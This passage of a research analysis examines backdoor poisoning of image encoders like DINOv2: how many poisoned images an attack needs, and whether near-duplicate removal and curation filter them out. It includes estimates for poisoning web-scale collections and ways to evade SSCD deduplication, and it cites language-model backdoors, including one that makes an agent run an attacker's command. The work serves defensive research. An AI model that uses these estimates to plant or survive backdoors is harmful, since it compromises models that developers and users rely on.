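There is even less evidence for brands and persons, since none of these experiments targeted either. An encoder should learn a logo easily, much as it learns a trigger, because a logo is a fixed pattern. Telling one face from another requires detail that a general-purpose encoder may not keep. If it doesn't, a classifier built on its embeddings would have no region that reliably corresponds to the person, with or without a backdoor. An attacker would also have to find a product that sorts pictures by that brand or person.

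### What an outsider can get

For most things people photograph, an image search will supply enough pictures of the target category. Three to a thousand are enough for every attack in the table that lets the attacker choose a target, except the versions that patched a whole category. Targets with few public pictures, such as a private person or an unreleased product, are harder, but the results with three reference images suggest that a handful might be enough even for these.

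The better attacks don't require the curator's copies of the pictures, which are expensive to obtain. Zhang and colleagues took their reference images from outside the encoder's training data, and their attack still worked. Having the curator's copies matters mainly for attacks that replace clean pictures with altered ones. An attacker can make such replacements in published lists by buying expired domains that hosted the pictures. But if those pictures were spread evenly across categories, buying every expired domain in LAION-400M would give the attacker control of less than 1% of the images of Rottweilers, for example.

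Poisoning a large share of a category is easy only when the category is rare, and it is still unclear whether an attacker needs to do so. Most experiments with a chosen target category used at least one poison for every ten clean images of that category, so attacks that need few reference images have rarely been tested with a low share of poisons.

The simplest useful test would be to remove the trucks from CIFAR-10 and run CorruptEncoder again. If the attack still failed, clean trucks could not have caused the failure. A better test would use ImageNet-100, keep the collection size and the 650 poisoned images fixed, and vary the number of clean images of the target category (0, 13, 130 and 1,300). With ten target categories and three random seeds, this would require training 120 encoders, which would take about 2,900 GPU-hours at the speed of Saha and colleagues' training runs.

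ImageNet-1k would allow a harder version of this test. It contains more than a hundred dog breeds, so an attacker whose target was "dog" would face well over 100,000 clean pictures, or about 200 for each poison. Researchers could repeat both versions with 3, 50 and 650 reference images, and with similar categories removed from the collection. If the success rate held steady as clean pictures were added, an attacker would need only a few saved photographs of the target category, whether it was common, like dogs, or rare, like komondors. If the rate fell steadily, common categories would have some protection. The results without similar categories would show whether rare ones have any.

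## Whether the number or the fraction of poisoned images matters

In the original patch attack, Saha and colleagues poisoned 0.5% of their collection, or about 650 images. DINOv2's developers started from a pool of about 1.2 billion web images. Poisoning 0.5% of that pool would take 6 million images, and poisoning 0.05%, the lowest fraction Saha and colleagues tried, would take 600,000. The original 650 images would make up only about 0.00005% of the pool.

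If the number of poisons is what makes an attack work, 650 might be enough for a collection of any size. If the fraction is what matters, the attacker needs millions. If it is the category share, the attacker needs millions of poisons for a common category but only hundreds for a very rare one. (Curation changes all these figures, because the developer trains on only part of the pool.)

### What the image-only experiments show

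Saha and colleagues tested how their attack weakens with less poison, using MoCo v2 on ImageNet-100 and averaging over their targets.

| Poisoned images | Fraction of the collection | Share of the target category | Average false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 1,300 | 1% | all | 1,683 |
| about 650 | 0.5% | half | 461 |
| about 65 | 0.05% | a twentieth | close to the 23 of a clean encoder |

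Halving the amount of poison cut the false positives by almost three quarters. In the 1% runs, the collection also had no clean pictures of the target left, which may have strengthened the attack.

This series can't show which measure matters, because all three fell by the same factor at each step. Saha and colleagues describe their attack as failing at fractions below 0.05%, but they could equally have described it as failing below 65 images or below a twentieth of the category. They seem to have suspected that the number matters. They pointed out that a larger collection with more pictures of one category could hold many poisoned images at a low fraction, so "a few hundred images" might be enough for an efficient attack, but they did not test this.

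Their run on the full ImageNet-1k gives a better comparison, although they did not design it for this purpose. They poisoned all of the roughly 1,300 pictures of Rottweilers. This was the same number of images and the same share of the category as in the 1% runs on ImageNet-100, but only 0.1% of the whole collection. The success rate was about 2%, compared with an average of 34% in the smaller collection. Taken at face value, this is evidence that the fraction matters a great deal.

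However, the classifier also had to choose among a thousand classes instead of a hundred, and it labeled many triggered pictures as the wrong breed of dog. Some of the drop is therefore due to a harder test rather than a weaker backdoor.

The attack on cats in general used the same number of poisons as the Rottweiler attack, and the same fraction of ImageNet-1k, but poisoned only a tenth of each cat category. It still produced more false positives for one kind of cat than the Rottweiler attack did for Rottweilers, so the small share of each category did not prevent the attack from working. However, the ten cat categories may have reinforced each other, and each attack was run only once.

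Two later groups varied the size of the collection. Zhang and colleagues trained encoders on ImageNet subsets of different sizes and found that their composite attack, CorruptEncoder, had high success rates on all of them. They concluded that the attack does not depend on the size of the collection. By default they poisoned 650 images, or 0.5% of the collection, but they do not specify in their main text whether they kept the number or the fraction constant as the collection grew. If they kept the number at 650, they poisoned only 0.065% of a subset of a million images, and the result is good evidence that the number matters. If they kept the fraction at 0.5%, they poisoned 5,000 images in that subset, and the result is what one would expect if the fraction matters.

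CorruptEncoder's success rate also rose quickly and then levelled off as Zhang and colleagues added poison. If it had already levelled off by 0.5%, a smaller fraction would have worked nearly as well, and scaling up from 0.5% overstates how much poison this attack needs under any of the rules.

Liu and colleagues kept the fraction at 1% in their PoisonedEncoder attack on single pictures. They used 500 poisons in CIFAR-10, 1,000 in Tiny-ImageNet (a set of 100,000 small images) and about 12,800 in the full ImageNet collection. Against the classifier that checks faces for masks, the attack succeeded in nine of ten trials with CIFAR-10, all ten with Tiny-ImageNet and seven of ten with ImageNet. These results roughly fit the fraction rule, but they would also fit if 500 poisons were enough for all three collections. Liu and colleagues would have needed to test 500 poisons in ImageNet to tell which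 explanation is right.

They also found that attacking three classifiers at once worked as well as attacking each separately, provided each attack poisoned its own 1% of the images. When the three attacks shared a single 1%, success fell. They concluded that success depends on the poisoning rate per classifier, but these tests used one collection, where cutting the rate to a third also cuts the number of poisoned images to a third.

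### A theoretical argument for the fraction

*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) provides the best-known theoretical support for the fraction rule. Let n be the number of clean examples that the best learning method needs to classify a given input correctly with reasonable probability. The conjecture is that no defence can tolerate more than N/n poisoned examples in a training set of N, up to a constant factor. The tolerable fraction is then about 1/n, whatever the size of the training set. If a task needs 1,000 clean examples, the limit is roughly 1,000 poisoned examples in a million, or a million in a billion.

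Intuitively, if a learner needs n examples to understand the task, and N/n of the N examples are poisoned, then a random draw of n examples contains one poisoned example on average, because n × (N/n) / N = 1. The learner can no longer count on getting enough clean examples to learn from.

In a more careful version of this argument, the training data could come from either of two sources, U and V, and the correct answer for some input depends on which. Let δ be the total variation distance between them, which is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. With n examples, a learner's chance of giving a particular answer can differ between the two sources by at most nδ, so the learner needs at least roughly 1/δ examples to tell them apart. An attacker can make N examples from U look exactly like N examples from V by altering δN of them on average. If the number n that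 the learner needs is close to 1/δ, the attacker alters about N/n examples. Some pairs of sources take far more than 1/δ examples to tell apart, so this argument supports the conjecture but doesn't prove it in general.

Wang, Levine and Feizi prove the scaling for three kinds of task:

- The inputs already fall into k perfect clusters and the learner only has to find out which label belongs to which cluster. This takes about k clean examples, and an attacker can defeat any defence by altering about N/k.
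- There are m unrelated inputs whose labels the learner can only memorise. The corresponding figures are m and N/m.
- Each class forms a round, bell-shaped cloud of points. The number of examples needed then also depends on how much closer the input is to its own class than to the next one.

None of these tasks resembles training an image encoder. The first is the closest, since Wang, Levine and Feizi compare it to classifying with a perfect feature extractor. But that corresponds to the step after the encoder is trained, when a user fits a probe to clean labels, and the attacker in the attacks on encoders doesn't tamper with that step.

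More importantly, the conjecture concerns the best possible defence, and ordinary training may fail with far fewer poisons. One defence that approaches the limit, Deep Partition Aggregation, splits the training set into separate parts, trains a model on each, and combines their predictions by vote. Each poison lies in one part and can change at most one vote, so a larger training set, with more parts, can tolerate more poisons. DINOv2's developers instead trained one large network on all their images, without this defence. An earlier result that Wang, Levine and Feizi cite also depends on using a suitable defence. It shows that such a defence can in principle work whenever the number of poisons grows more slowly than the training set.

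The tolerable fraction could also be very small. If a good encoder needs at least a million images, loosely applying the conjecture to DINOv2's 142 million images gives a limit of about 142 poisons, fewer than the 650 in the original attack. This estimate goes well beyond what anyone has proved, since the conjecture concerns labeled data and has an unknown constant. Still, it shows that tolerating a fixed fraction of poisons is reassuring only if that fraction is large.

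According to *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023), the conjecture overestimates attacks that aim to cause errors on many inputs, because it lets the attacker choose a separate set of poisons for each input. A backdoor also has to work on many pictures with one set of poisons, although those pictures share a trigger. But Wang, Levine and Feizi also cite a proof that replacing roughly √N examples can be enough for an attack to succeed when its goal already has some chance of happening unaided. For 1.2 billion images, √N is about 35,000 (ignoring smaller factors), or 0.003% of the images.

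### Language models poisoned by 250 documents

The strongest evidence that the number matters comes from language models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Larger models got proportionally more text, from about 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (pieces of words). They added 100, 250 or 500 documents in which a trigger phrase preceded gibberish, then tested whether the phrase made the trained models produce gibberish.

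The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the tokens for the smallest model and only 0.00016% for the largest. The backdoor also appeared at about the same point in training, after the models had processed similar numbers of poisoned documents.

The larger models were also trained on more clean text, and since larger models tend to learn from fewer examples, their size could have offset the dilution. Souly and colleagues partly addressed this by training the two smaller models on half and twice the usual amount of text, which barely changed the result. They also fine-tuned one fixed model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, to switch from English to German after a trigger. Whether there were 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 training examples, the attack needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to pass an 80% success rate. In a formula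 they fitted to these results, the number needed hardly grows with the size of the dataset, increasing roughly as the logarithm of its logarithm.

The number of poisoned examples needed is constant only if everything else stays the same. When the group varied GPT-3.5 Turbo's learning rate, which sets how much each example changes the model, the number needed ranged from 20 to 90. The behaviour was also easy to learn. Anthropic, the AI company whose researchers worked on the study with two British institutes, limits the finding to simple backdoors that trigger low-stakes behaviour.

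The attack in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026) has a harder goal. It tries to make a model that operates a computer run an attacker's command, and the backdoor has to survive several later stages of clean training. The table gives the results for a 4-billion-parameter model with a rare string of characters as the trigger. An attack counts as successful if the model issues the command in at least one of 32 attempts.

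| Fraction of the training text | Poisoned documents | Success after all training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 500,000 | 20.0% |
| 0.01% | about 50,000 | 0.8% |
| 0.0005% | 2,500 | 1.4% |

At the lowest fraction, the attack almost always failed, even with ten times as many documents as Souly and colleagues had needed. These results show that 250 documents are not always enough, but they do not refute the number rule, because the amount of text was fixed and so the number and fraction again fell together. Each row is a single run, so the slight rise from 0.8% to 1.4% is probably noise.

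Later training may account for some of the failure. Souly and colleagues found that fine-tuning on examples of the correct behaviour almost eliminated the backdoor in one of their models. Training a probe on a frozen encoder does not change the encoder, so the results before later training are the better guide for image encoders.

### Captioned images

CLIP-style models are closer to DINOv2 than language models are, because half of a CLIP-style model is an image encoder. Carlini and Terzis trained such models on two collections and tried to make each model misclassify one chosen picture. They succeeded 40% of the time with 3 poisoned pictures among the 3 million in Conceptual Captions, and 20% of the time with 15 among 15 million from YFCC, a collection of Flickr images.

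Carlini and Terzis take this as a sign that the larger collection isn't much harder to poison. But the fraction was the same in both collections, 0.0001%, and the attack with five times as many poisons succeeded half as often. If the number alone mattered, that attack should have succeeded more often. The comparison fits the fraction rule at least as well. However, the two collections have different pictures and captions, and each rate comes from 32 models, so some of the gap could be chance.

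In their more useful test, they kept the number of poisons fixed and varied the size of Conceptual Captions from 50,000 to 3 million pictures. This time they planted a backdoor and measured how much more similar the embeddings of two pictures with the trigger were than those of two ordinary pictures, which takes much less computation than estimating a success rate. With 300 poisons, the difference was almost constant over the whole range, but with 75 it was constant up to a million pictures and smaller at 2 and 3 million.

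Carlini and Terzis suggest that once the poisons pass some threshold, the collection can grow without weakening the attack. Their results don't show whether that threshold is a number or a fraction. The effect of 75 poisons began to fade when they made up somewhere between 0.0075% and 0.004% of the collection. In the largest collection tested, 300 poisons still made up 0.01%, which is above that range. They would fall within it in a collection of 4 to 8 million images, which Carlini and Terzis did not try because of the cost. If the threshold is a fraction, an attacker would need between 45,000 and 90,000 poisons in a collection of 1.2 billion images, which is far more than 650 but far fewer than 6 million.

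The later test by Carlini and colleagues on LAION-400M shows that poisoning 0.00025% of the images can be enough to change how a model labels a single picture. It doesn't settle whether the number or the fraction matters either, since they did not report using fewer poisoned images or a smaller collection.

Larger models were easier to poison. Carlini and Terzis's backdoor attack never worked on a model with 1 million parameters, sometimes worked on one with 5 million, and always worked on one with 30 million. Attacks also succeeded more often on larger models in the study of agentic backdoors, where the smallest and largest models had the same training text. DINOv2's largest encoder has roughly a hundred times as many parameters as the ResNet-18 used in most image-only experiments. If the trend also holds for models trained only on images, those experiments understate how vulnerable that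 encoder is to a few poisoned images.

### Why unlabeled images give a weaker signal

The results for text and captions may not carry over to DINOv2, because each poison teaches the model something different.

A language model learns to predict each token x from the context c before it, by reducing −log p(x | c). A poisoned document contains both the trigger and the exact output that the attacker wants after it, so it directly trains the model to produce that output. In the tests by Souly and colleagues, each poisoned document had 400 to 900 gibberish tokens after the trigger, and each of those tokens was a training example. Ordinary text doesn't contain the trigger, so it has no examples that teach the model to respond to it differently.

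A caption is less direct, but it still names the target. Training makes the embeddings of a picture and its caption more similar, so if a triggered picture has a caption about basketball, the picture's embedding moves towards "basketball". Carlini and Terzis point out that the model could also lower its error by changing the caption's embedding, which wouldn't help the attacker. They used many different captions so that changing the picture's embedding would be easier.

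Training on images alone provides no such target. If both views of a patched Rottweiler contain the patch, the encoder might match them by the patch alone and place images with the patch in a separate region of the embedding space, far from Rottweilers. With composite poisons, many pairs of random crops do not link the object to the trigger. Each poisoned image should therefore strengthen the backdoor less than a poisoned document or caption does, although no one seems to have measured how much less.

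This difference affects how many poisons an attacker needs, but not necessarily how that number grows with the collection. Clean images, like clean text, almost never contain the trigger, so adding millions of them supplies few direct counterexamples. The fraction therefore probably matters less for a backdoor than for an attack that contradicts what the clean data teach, though the image-only experiments so far can't confirm this inference. Adding clean images could still weaken a backdoor indirectly, by changing where the encoder places the target category or by leading it to devote less of its capacity to a rare pattern.

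Carlini and Terzis also found that models misclassified triggered pictures when they compared them with written descriptions of the classes, but that a linear probe on the same model was sometimes unaffected. They did not explain the difference. People who use an image-only encoder have no text to compare with and often use a probe, so the success rates for captioned models may overstate the danger to them.

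### How often training would use each poison

Oquab and colleagues trained DINOv2 for 625,000 steps on batches of 3,072 images. That is 1.92 billion images in total, or about 13.5 passes through the collection of 142 million. If 650 images in the collection were poisoned, the average batch would contain 650 × 3,072 / 142 million = 0.014 of them, or one every 71 batches. The encoder would process poisoned images about 8,800 times in total.

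The table compares this with some of the experiments. The last two rows are hypothetical.

| Training run | Poisons | Fraction | Passes | Total appearances of a poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saha and colleagues, ImageNet-100 | 650 | 0.5% | 200 | 130,000 |
| Liu and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 500 | 1% | 300 | 150,000 |
| Carlini and Terzis, captioned images | 300 | 0.01% | 30 | 9,000 |
| Souly and colleagues, largest language model | 250 | 0.00016% of tokens | 1 | 250 |
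| Collection the size of DINOv2's | 650 | 0.0005% | 13.5 | about 8,800 |
| Collection of 2 billion images, used once | 650 | 0.00003% | 1 | 650 |

If an attack's strength depends on the total number of times poisoned images appear in training, 650 poisons would be about 15 times weaker in DINOv2's collection than in ImageNet-100. The attacker could compensate by using about 9,600 poisons, still only 0.007% of the collection. For 2 billion images used once each, as in the main runs by Fan and colleagues, the attacker would need 130,000. Both figures are more than the attacker would need if only the number of poisons mattered, but fewer than if only the fraction mattered. These estimates assume that repeating a poison is as useful as adding a new one, which probably undervalues new poisons, although random cropping makes each repeat slightly different.

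The long gaps between poisons seem like less of an obstacle. Souly and colleagues continued training a backdoored language model on clean text and found that the backdoor weakened only slowly over more than 1,700 steps. If image encoders forget at a similar pace, 71 clean batches would erase little of a poison's effect.

Spreading the poisons out may help the attacker. When Souly and colleagues packed more poisons into each batch, they needed more in total. They suggest that a model has to take a certain number of separate training steps on poisoned data, so several poisons in one step are partly wasted. Liu and colleagues used batches of 512 with about five poisons in each, so their 150,000 appearances took place in fewer than 30,000 steps. In a run like DINOv2's, almost every one of the 8,800 appearances would fall in a separate step. The CIFAR-10 encoders therefore had about 17 times as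 many poison appearances as a DINOv2-sized run would give, but only about three times as many steps containing poisons.

Contrastive training is another reason why poisons would be less effective when several share a batch. It pushes different images apart, so it penalises the encoder for treating two poisons in the same batch as alike because of their shared trigger. With one poison every 71 batches, two would almost never share a batch. No published experiment on image encoders seems to have tested either effect.

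### An experiment that would separate the rules

To find out which measure matters, researchers would have to change one while holding the other two constant. ImageNet-1k is large enough for this if the target is a broad group such as dogs, because it has well over 100,000 dog pictures. In the design below, the dog pictures include the poisons.

| What differs from the baseline | Images in the collection | Dog pictures | Poisons | Fraction | Category share |
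|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 100,000 | 2,000 | 500 | 0.5% | 25% |
| Fraction | 1,000,000 | 2,000 | 500 | 0.05% | 25% |
| Category share | 100,000 | 20,000 | 500 | 0.5% | 2.5% |
| Number | 1,000,000 | 20,000 | 5,000 | 0.5% | 25% |

If the fraction is what matters, the attack should weaken only when the researchers add 900,000 unrelated pictures. If the category share is what matters, it should weaken only when they replace other pictures with clean pictures of dogs. If the number is what matters, neither change should affect the attack, but 5,000 poisons should work better than 500. All the encoders would need the same probe with the same classes, to avoid the problem that makes the ImageNet-1k result hard to interpret. The attack should also succeed about half the time at baseline, because if it nearly always worked, it would have little room to improve and a modest loss of strength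 might not show.

Researchers would have to train some encoders on the million-image collections for as many passes as the baseline, so that each poisoned image appears equally often, and others for as many steps as the baseline, so that each appears a tenth as often. The second setup matches what happens when a developer uses a larger collection without training for longer. Comparing the two would show how much it matters how often the encoder sees each poisoned image. At the speed of the original experiments by Saha and colleagues, the six kinds of run would take about 440 GPU-hours. With three random seeds and two targets (dogs and birds, for example), the total would be about 2,700 GPU-hours, plus the time to train clean encoders for comparison.

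The result may not fit any of the rules exactly. If the number of poisons needed grew with the square root of the collection's size, a collection ten times larger would need about three times as many. Scaling the 650 poisons in ImageNet-100 up to DINOv2's 142 million images would then give about 21,000, which a determined group could manage but a casual one could not. Estimating the growth rate would be more useful than choosing between the rules, and testing collections of 10 million and 100 million images would show whether that rate holds at larger sizes.

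## Whether removing near-duplicates removes poisoned images

Poisoned images can affect a model only if they remain in the dataset when training starts, and developers discard many images before then. An early step is usually deduplication, which removes images that are identical or nearly identical to others in the pool. Many laboratory poisons are ordinary photographs with a patch pasted on, so a program that looks for edited copies might remove them by accident. No one appears to have published a test of this on poisons for image-only encoders, so the estimates below of how many poisons would survive are calculations and inferences from how the programs work.

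### How a copy detector compares images

The simplest deduplication compares file hashes, which finds only identical files. To find cropped or recompressed copies, developers compare embeddings made for copy detection. The DINOv2 team used a copy detector called SSCD, which Pizzi, Roy and colleagues (2022) introduced in *A Self-Supervised Descriptor for Image Copy Detection*. Pizzi and colleagues count two images as copies only if both come from the same original. An ordinary encoder is poorly suited to this because it gives all photographs of Rottweilers similar embeddings, while a copy detector has to distinguish photographs of different Rottweilers.

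SSCD is based on SimCLR and uses a ResNet-50 to turn each altered image into an embedding of 512 numbers, scaled to length one. Pizzi and colleagues added a second term, −(1/N) Σ log min‖z_i − z_j‖, to SimCLR's contrastive loss. The minimum is the distance from embedding z_i to the nearest embedding of a different image. This term is large when the embeddings of two different images almost coincide, and it shrinks quickly as they move apart. After training, SSCD compares two images by the cosine similarity of their embeddings, which is 1 when the embeddings are identical.

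SSCD learns to ignore the kinds of edits used in its training. Pizzi and colleagues flipped, cropped, recoloured and blurred the training images. In the fuller versions, they also rotated 10% of them, wrote text on 10%, pasted emoji of random sizes onto 20% and applied JPEG compression to 20%. For another 5%, they blended two pictures or moved a rectangle from one picture into another. A pasted emoji is much like a trigger patch, so SSCD should usually match a patched photograph to its original. It should also match pictures with a faint trigger like CTRL's to their originals, since blur and compression change an image at least as much.

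On DISC2021, a hard benchmark with 10,000 edited copies among 50,000 query images, SSCD scored 61.5 out of 100 for average precision, compared with 13.1 for SimCLR. It scored 98.1 on an easier benchmark. Pizzi and colleagues warn that SSCD has trouble when the copied part fills only a small area of a collage, and that it can wrongly match different photographs of the same landmark as copies.

### DINOv2's two passes

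Oquab and colleagues started with about 1.3 billion web images. To remove near-duplicates, they found each image's 64 nearest neighbours and linked it to any with a similarity above 0.6. If A was linked to B and B to C, all three belonged to one group, even if A and C were not very similar. They kept one image from each group, which left 1.1 billion.

They then removed images that resembled the benchmarks they planned to test the encoder on, such as ImageNet-1k, Food-101 and Oxford Pets. In this pass, they linked images with a similarity above 0.45 and discarded the whole group instead of keeping one image. This removed almost a third of the remaining images and left 744 million. Part of the reason may be that, at such a low threshold, long chains of links can connect one benchmark picture to many web images that only loosely resemble it.

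### How many laboratory poisons would survive

The 650 Rottweiler photographs that Saha and colleagues patched are also in ImageNet-1k. If someone had posted the patched versions online and DINOv2's crawler had collected them, SSCD should have matched nearly all of them to the originals, and the benchmark pass would have discarded them.

Whether removing near-duplicates would have removed the poisoned images depends on which benchmark images Oquab and colleagues compared with the web images, and they describe this in two ways. In their appendix, they say they used the training and test images of each benchmark. In the main text, they mention only validation and test images. The Rottweiler poisons were made from training images, so under the second description most of them would have stayed in the dataset. ImageNet-22k, a larger collection, was not one of the benchmarks, so patched copies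 of the roughly 13 million images it has beyond ImageNet-1k would probably have stayed under either description.

An attacker can easily avoid ImageNet pictures. Suppose the attacker patches 650 other photographs from the web, and the pool also contains the originals. If the developer keeps one image at random from each group of near-duplicates, the only poisoned image in a group of g survives with probability 1/g. About 325 of the 650 poisoned images would survive if each group held just the patched picture and its original, and about 65 if each held nine clean copies. If SSCD missed a tenth of the patched copies, the probability would be 0.1 + 0.9/g, and about 358 would survive with groups of two and 124 with groups of ten.

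Removing near-duplicates deletes the clean original whenever it keeps the poisoned copy. When each group is one poisoned image and its original, deduplication halves the number of poisoned images, but they still make up half of the images left from those groups. That helps the developer if the attack depends on the number of poisoned images, but not if it depends on their share of the category. It also replaces some of the developer's clean images with patched ones, which is otherwise hard for an attacker to do.

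A bigger uncertainty is whether the pool contains each poison's original. DINOv2's 1.3 billion images were a small part of the web, and far fewer than even DINOv3's Instagram pool. If the pool held only a tenth of the originals, nine in ten poisons would have nothing to match, and about 620 of the 650 would survive.

Popular photographs, however, have many copies. *SemDeDup* (Abbas, Tirumala and colleagues, 2023) found that half of the images in LAION-440M, a set of captioned web images, had at least one near-duplicate. If the same were true of the attacker's 650 photographs and all the originals were in the pool, at least half of the groups would contain three or more images. A poisoned image's average chance of survival would then be at most 0.5 × 1/2 + 0.5 × 1/3, or about 42%. *SemDeDup* used CLIP embeddings and a different threshold, so this is only a rough guide to the results SSCD would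 give.

#### Composites and new photographs

Whether deduplication removes composite poisons is harder to predict. CorruptEncoder uses 650 poisons, with about 217 sharing each of the three cut-outs. The duplicate pass would leave only three poisons if SSCD linked all those with the same cut-out, and all 650 if it linked none. SSCD's training included pictures with a rectangle from another image, but a cut-out on an unrelated background may be the kind of partial copy that it often misses.

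PoisonedEncoder may be more exposed to near-duplicate removal. According to *On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (2023), it combines target inputs with reference inputs at random. When the attacker wants only one picture misclassified, every poisoned image contains that picture, so a detector that recognised it could link them all. In Noisy Alignment, each poisoned image has its own reference image, so the poisoned images share less that a detector could use to link them.

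Poisoned images made from unpublished photographs have no published original to match. Someone who photographs several hundred dogs and adds a trigger before posting the pictures would probably lose few of them to near-duplicate removal, unless many showed the same dog in the same place.

The table shows the expected number of poisoned images, out of 650, that survive near-duplicate removal. Except in the last two rows, it assumes that the detector finds every match and that the developer keeps one image at random from each group.

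| Kind of poison | What the pool contains | Expected survivors |
|---|---|---|
| Patched web photographs | each original | 325 |
| Patched web photographs | each original and eight more clean copies | 65 |
| Patched web photographs | a tenth of the originals | about 620 |
| Composites from three reference images | all poisons with the same cut-out linked | 3 |
| Composites from three reference images | no poisons linked | 650 |
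| Patched new photographs | nothing similar | 650 |

The benchmark pass would remove more poisons. If it discarded them at the same rate as other images, about 440 of 650 would remain, but their share of the pool would not change. If none of the poisons has a match, the duplicate pass keeps them all while shrinking the pool from 1.3 to 1.1 billion images, which raises their share by about 18%.

An attack may still work after losing half or even nine tenths of its poisoned images, because the attacker can post more. In the worst row for patched photographs, posting 6,500 would leave 650. Posting the same patched picture repeatedly would not help, because the developer keeps at most one image from each group of near-duplicates.

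### Which copy the developer keeps

The calculation assumes that developers choose which duplicate to keep at random, but some use a rule. SemDeDup sorts images into 50,000 clusters by their CLIP embeddings and looks for duplicates within each cluster. From each group of duplicates, it keeps the image least similar to the centre of the cluster. A trigger may make a picture slightly less typical, in which case this rule would favour the poisoned image over the original. *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025) describes a similar process for video that keeps the version with the highest resolution.

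Developers could change which duplicate they keep with little effect on accuracy. Abbas and colleagues trained CLIP models on data from which they had removed 60% of the images, and tried three ways of choosing which duplicate to keep. Accuracy on ImageNet was 66.9% when they kept the least typical image or a random one, and 66.7% when they kept the most typical. A developer who recorded when the crawler first found each image could also keep the oldest copy, which would often be the clean original. No one seems to have tested whether changing the rule in either way removes more poisoned images.

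### The closest tests

The nearest published test is in *Poisoned-MRAG* (2025), which covers attacks in a different setting, where systems look up images and text in a database before answering a question. Removing images with identical SHA-256 hashes weakened an attack that used the same image in every poison for a given question, but had no effect on one that used newly generated images with small alterations. This fits the distinction between repeated and new pictures, although a hash check is much weaker than SSCD and the experiment did not involve training an encoder.

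Tests on text and code are less directly relevant, but they used material that protesters actually publish. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, studied Poison Fountain, a service that feeds faulty text and code to AI crawlers. About two thirds of the code samples contained invented facts, misused functions or broken logic. Yet 93.6% of the samples passed a public cleaning process that includes near-duplicate removal, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub. They also examined pages from programs that trap crawlers in endless mazes of generated text. Only 16.4% of these pages passed at first, but a trivial formatting change raised that to 91.9%.

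Some of this material had already reached Common Crawl, where the group found 564 distinct documents from three addresses that people had disclosed on Reddit. The group did not trace altered images, though the communities they studied discussed altering images more than poisoning text. If artists post only the altered version of a new picture, a copy detector has no clean version to match it with.

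In *Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness*, Gupta and Passerone (2026) consider DINOv2's process, which includes deduplication, vulnerable to poisoning. They propose a separate detector for poisoned images instead of relying on deduplication.

### Why duplicate removal is not a defence

Carlini and Terzis include duplicate removal in their objection to automatic cleaning, and point out that small changes to a picture defeat a search for exact duplicates. They also argue more broadly that attackers will always be able to evade duplicate detectors, because any detector built on a neural network is vulnerable to adversarial examples.

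Their example does not apply to SSCD, which learns to ignore blur, compression and other changes much larger than those needed to defeat exact matching. But the broader argument still applies. Pizzi and colleagues describe copy detection for content moderation as adversarial and acknowledge that publishing their research could help people evade it. Their model is public, as are DINOv2's thresholds, so an attacker can check in advance whether a picture would match. However, the altered picture must still resemble the target category, and the trigger must still work after training. No published experiment seems to have measured how hard it is to evade SSCD while meeting both conditions.

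More fundamentally, an attacker who uses new pictures does not need to evade a copy detector, which can show that two images have the same source but not that either is harmful. Abbas and colleagues state that SemDeDup does not address the "removal of bad or misleading data", and that it is unclear what would count as a misleading example in self-supervised learning.

Developers also choose their thresholds for other reasons. Abbas and colleagues adjusted theirs to get a dataset of the size they wanted. Oquab and colleagues wanted more varied training data and a fair test of the encoder. A looser definition of a duplicate would remove more poisons, but also more clean images. *MONET* (2026), which describes an open dataset for image generators, reports that SSCD wrongly matched pictures made from the same template. With a very loose threshold, SemDeDup removes different photographs of similar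 things, so it would remove some patched Rottweilers along with some clean ones.

Deduplication is probably a better defence against some attacks on captioned data. Carlini and Terzis repeated one chosen picture with many different captions to make a model misclassify it. SemDeDup ignores captions, so it should keep only one copy if all the copies fall in the same cluster. For a backdoor, Carlini and Terzis put the trigger on a different picture each time, which leaves far fewer duplicates to find. The backdoor attack also matters more for an image-only encoder.

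### What newer pipelines do

Deduplication is still common, but it happens at different points in the process. Fu and colleagues followed DINOv2's approach for LingBot-Vision and had about 143 million images left after selection and deduplication. How well DINOv3's data was deduplicated is less clear. Siméoni and colleagues chose the largest part by clustering and another part by a retrieval method similar to DINOv2's. That method may or may not have included DINOv2's steps for removing duplicates and benchmark images.

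MONET's developers first used perceptual hashing, a simpler method that compares the coarse structure of images. They then ran SSCD with 64 neighbours per image, as Oquab and colleagues had done, and removed another 5.22 million images. The second step matters for patched photographs because SSCD finds edits that perceptual hashing misses, such as large crops and added watermarks.

Near-duplicates can make up most of a specialised collection. For *EndoDINO*, an encoder for images from inside the digestive tract, Dermyer, Kalra and Schwartz (2025) started with 3.5 billion video frames. They kept five frames per second instead of 30, which would leave roughly 580 million, and removing near-duplicates left 112 million. If an attacker managed to add a patched video to such an archive, this step would remove most of its frames, since consecutive frames look almost the same. One patched frame from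 each of several hundred different videos would be more likely to survive.

### A test that needs no encoder training

Researchers could measure how many poisons survive deduplication without training an encoder. They would add poisons to their own copy of a public pool of web images, run the public SSCD model with DINOv2's settings, and count the poisons left after each pass. The poisons should include patched copies of photographs in the pool, patched copies of photographs not in it, composites that share reference images, and new photographs.

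The researchers should also run the same test without the trigger. If copies with and without it survived equally often, the trigger would make no difference to deduplication. They should report how similar each poison was to its source, because the result would depend heavily on the threshold if the similarity were 0.61, but not if it were 0.95. Varying the rule for which copy to keep would show whether keeping the oldest one helps.

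The test would take little compute. Oquab and colleagues did all of DINOv2's deduplication and image selection in less than two days on 160 GPUs, or under 7,700 GPU-hours. If compute grows in proportion to the number of images, a pool of 13 million, a hundredth the size of theirs, would take less than 80 GPU-hours. Small pools contain fewer chance matches, so the researchers would need to repeat the test at two or three sizes before applying the survival rates to a billion images.

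## Whether selection by seed images filters or concentrates poisoned images

After removing near-duplicates, DINOv2's developers had about 744 million web images left. They kept only those that resembled seed images, which are trusted pictures from public research datasets. This removes some poisoned images but also most of the clean ones, so the remaining poisoned images could make up a larger fraction of the collection.

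### How DINOv2 used its seed images

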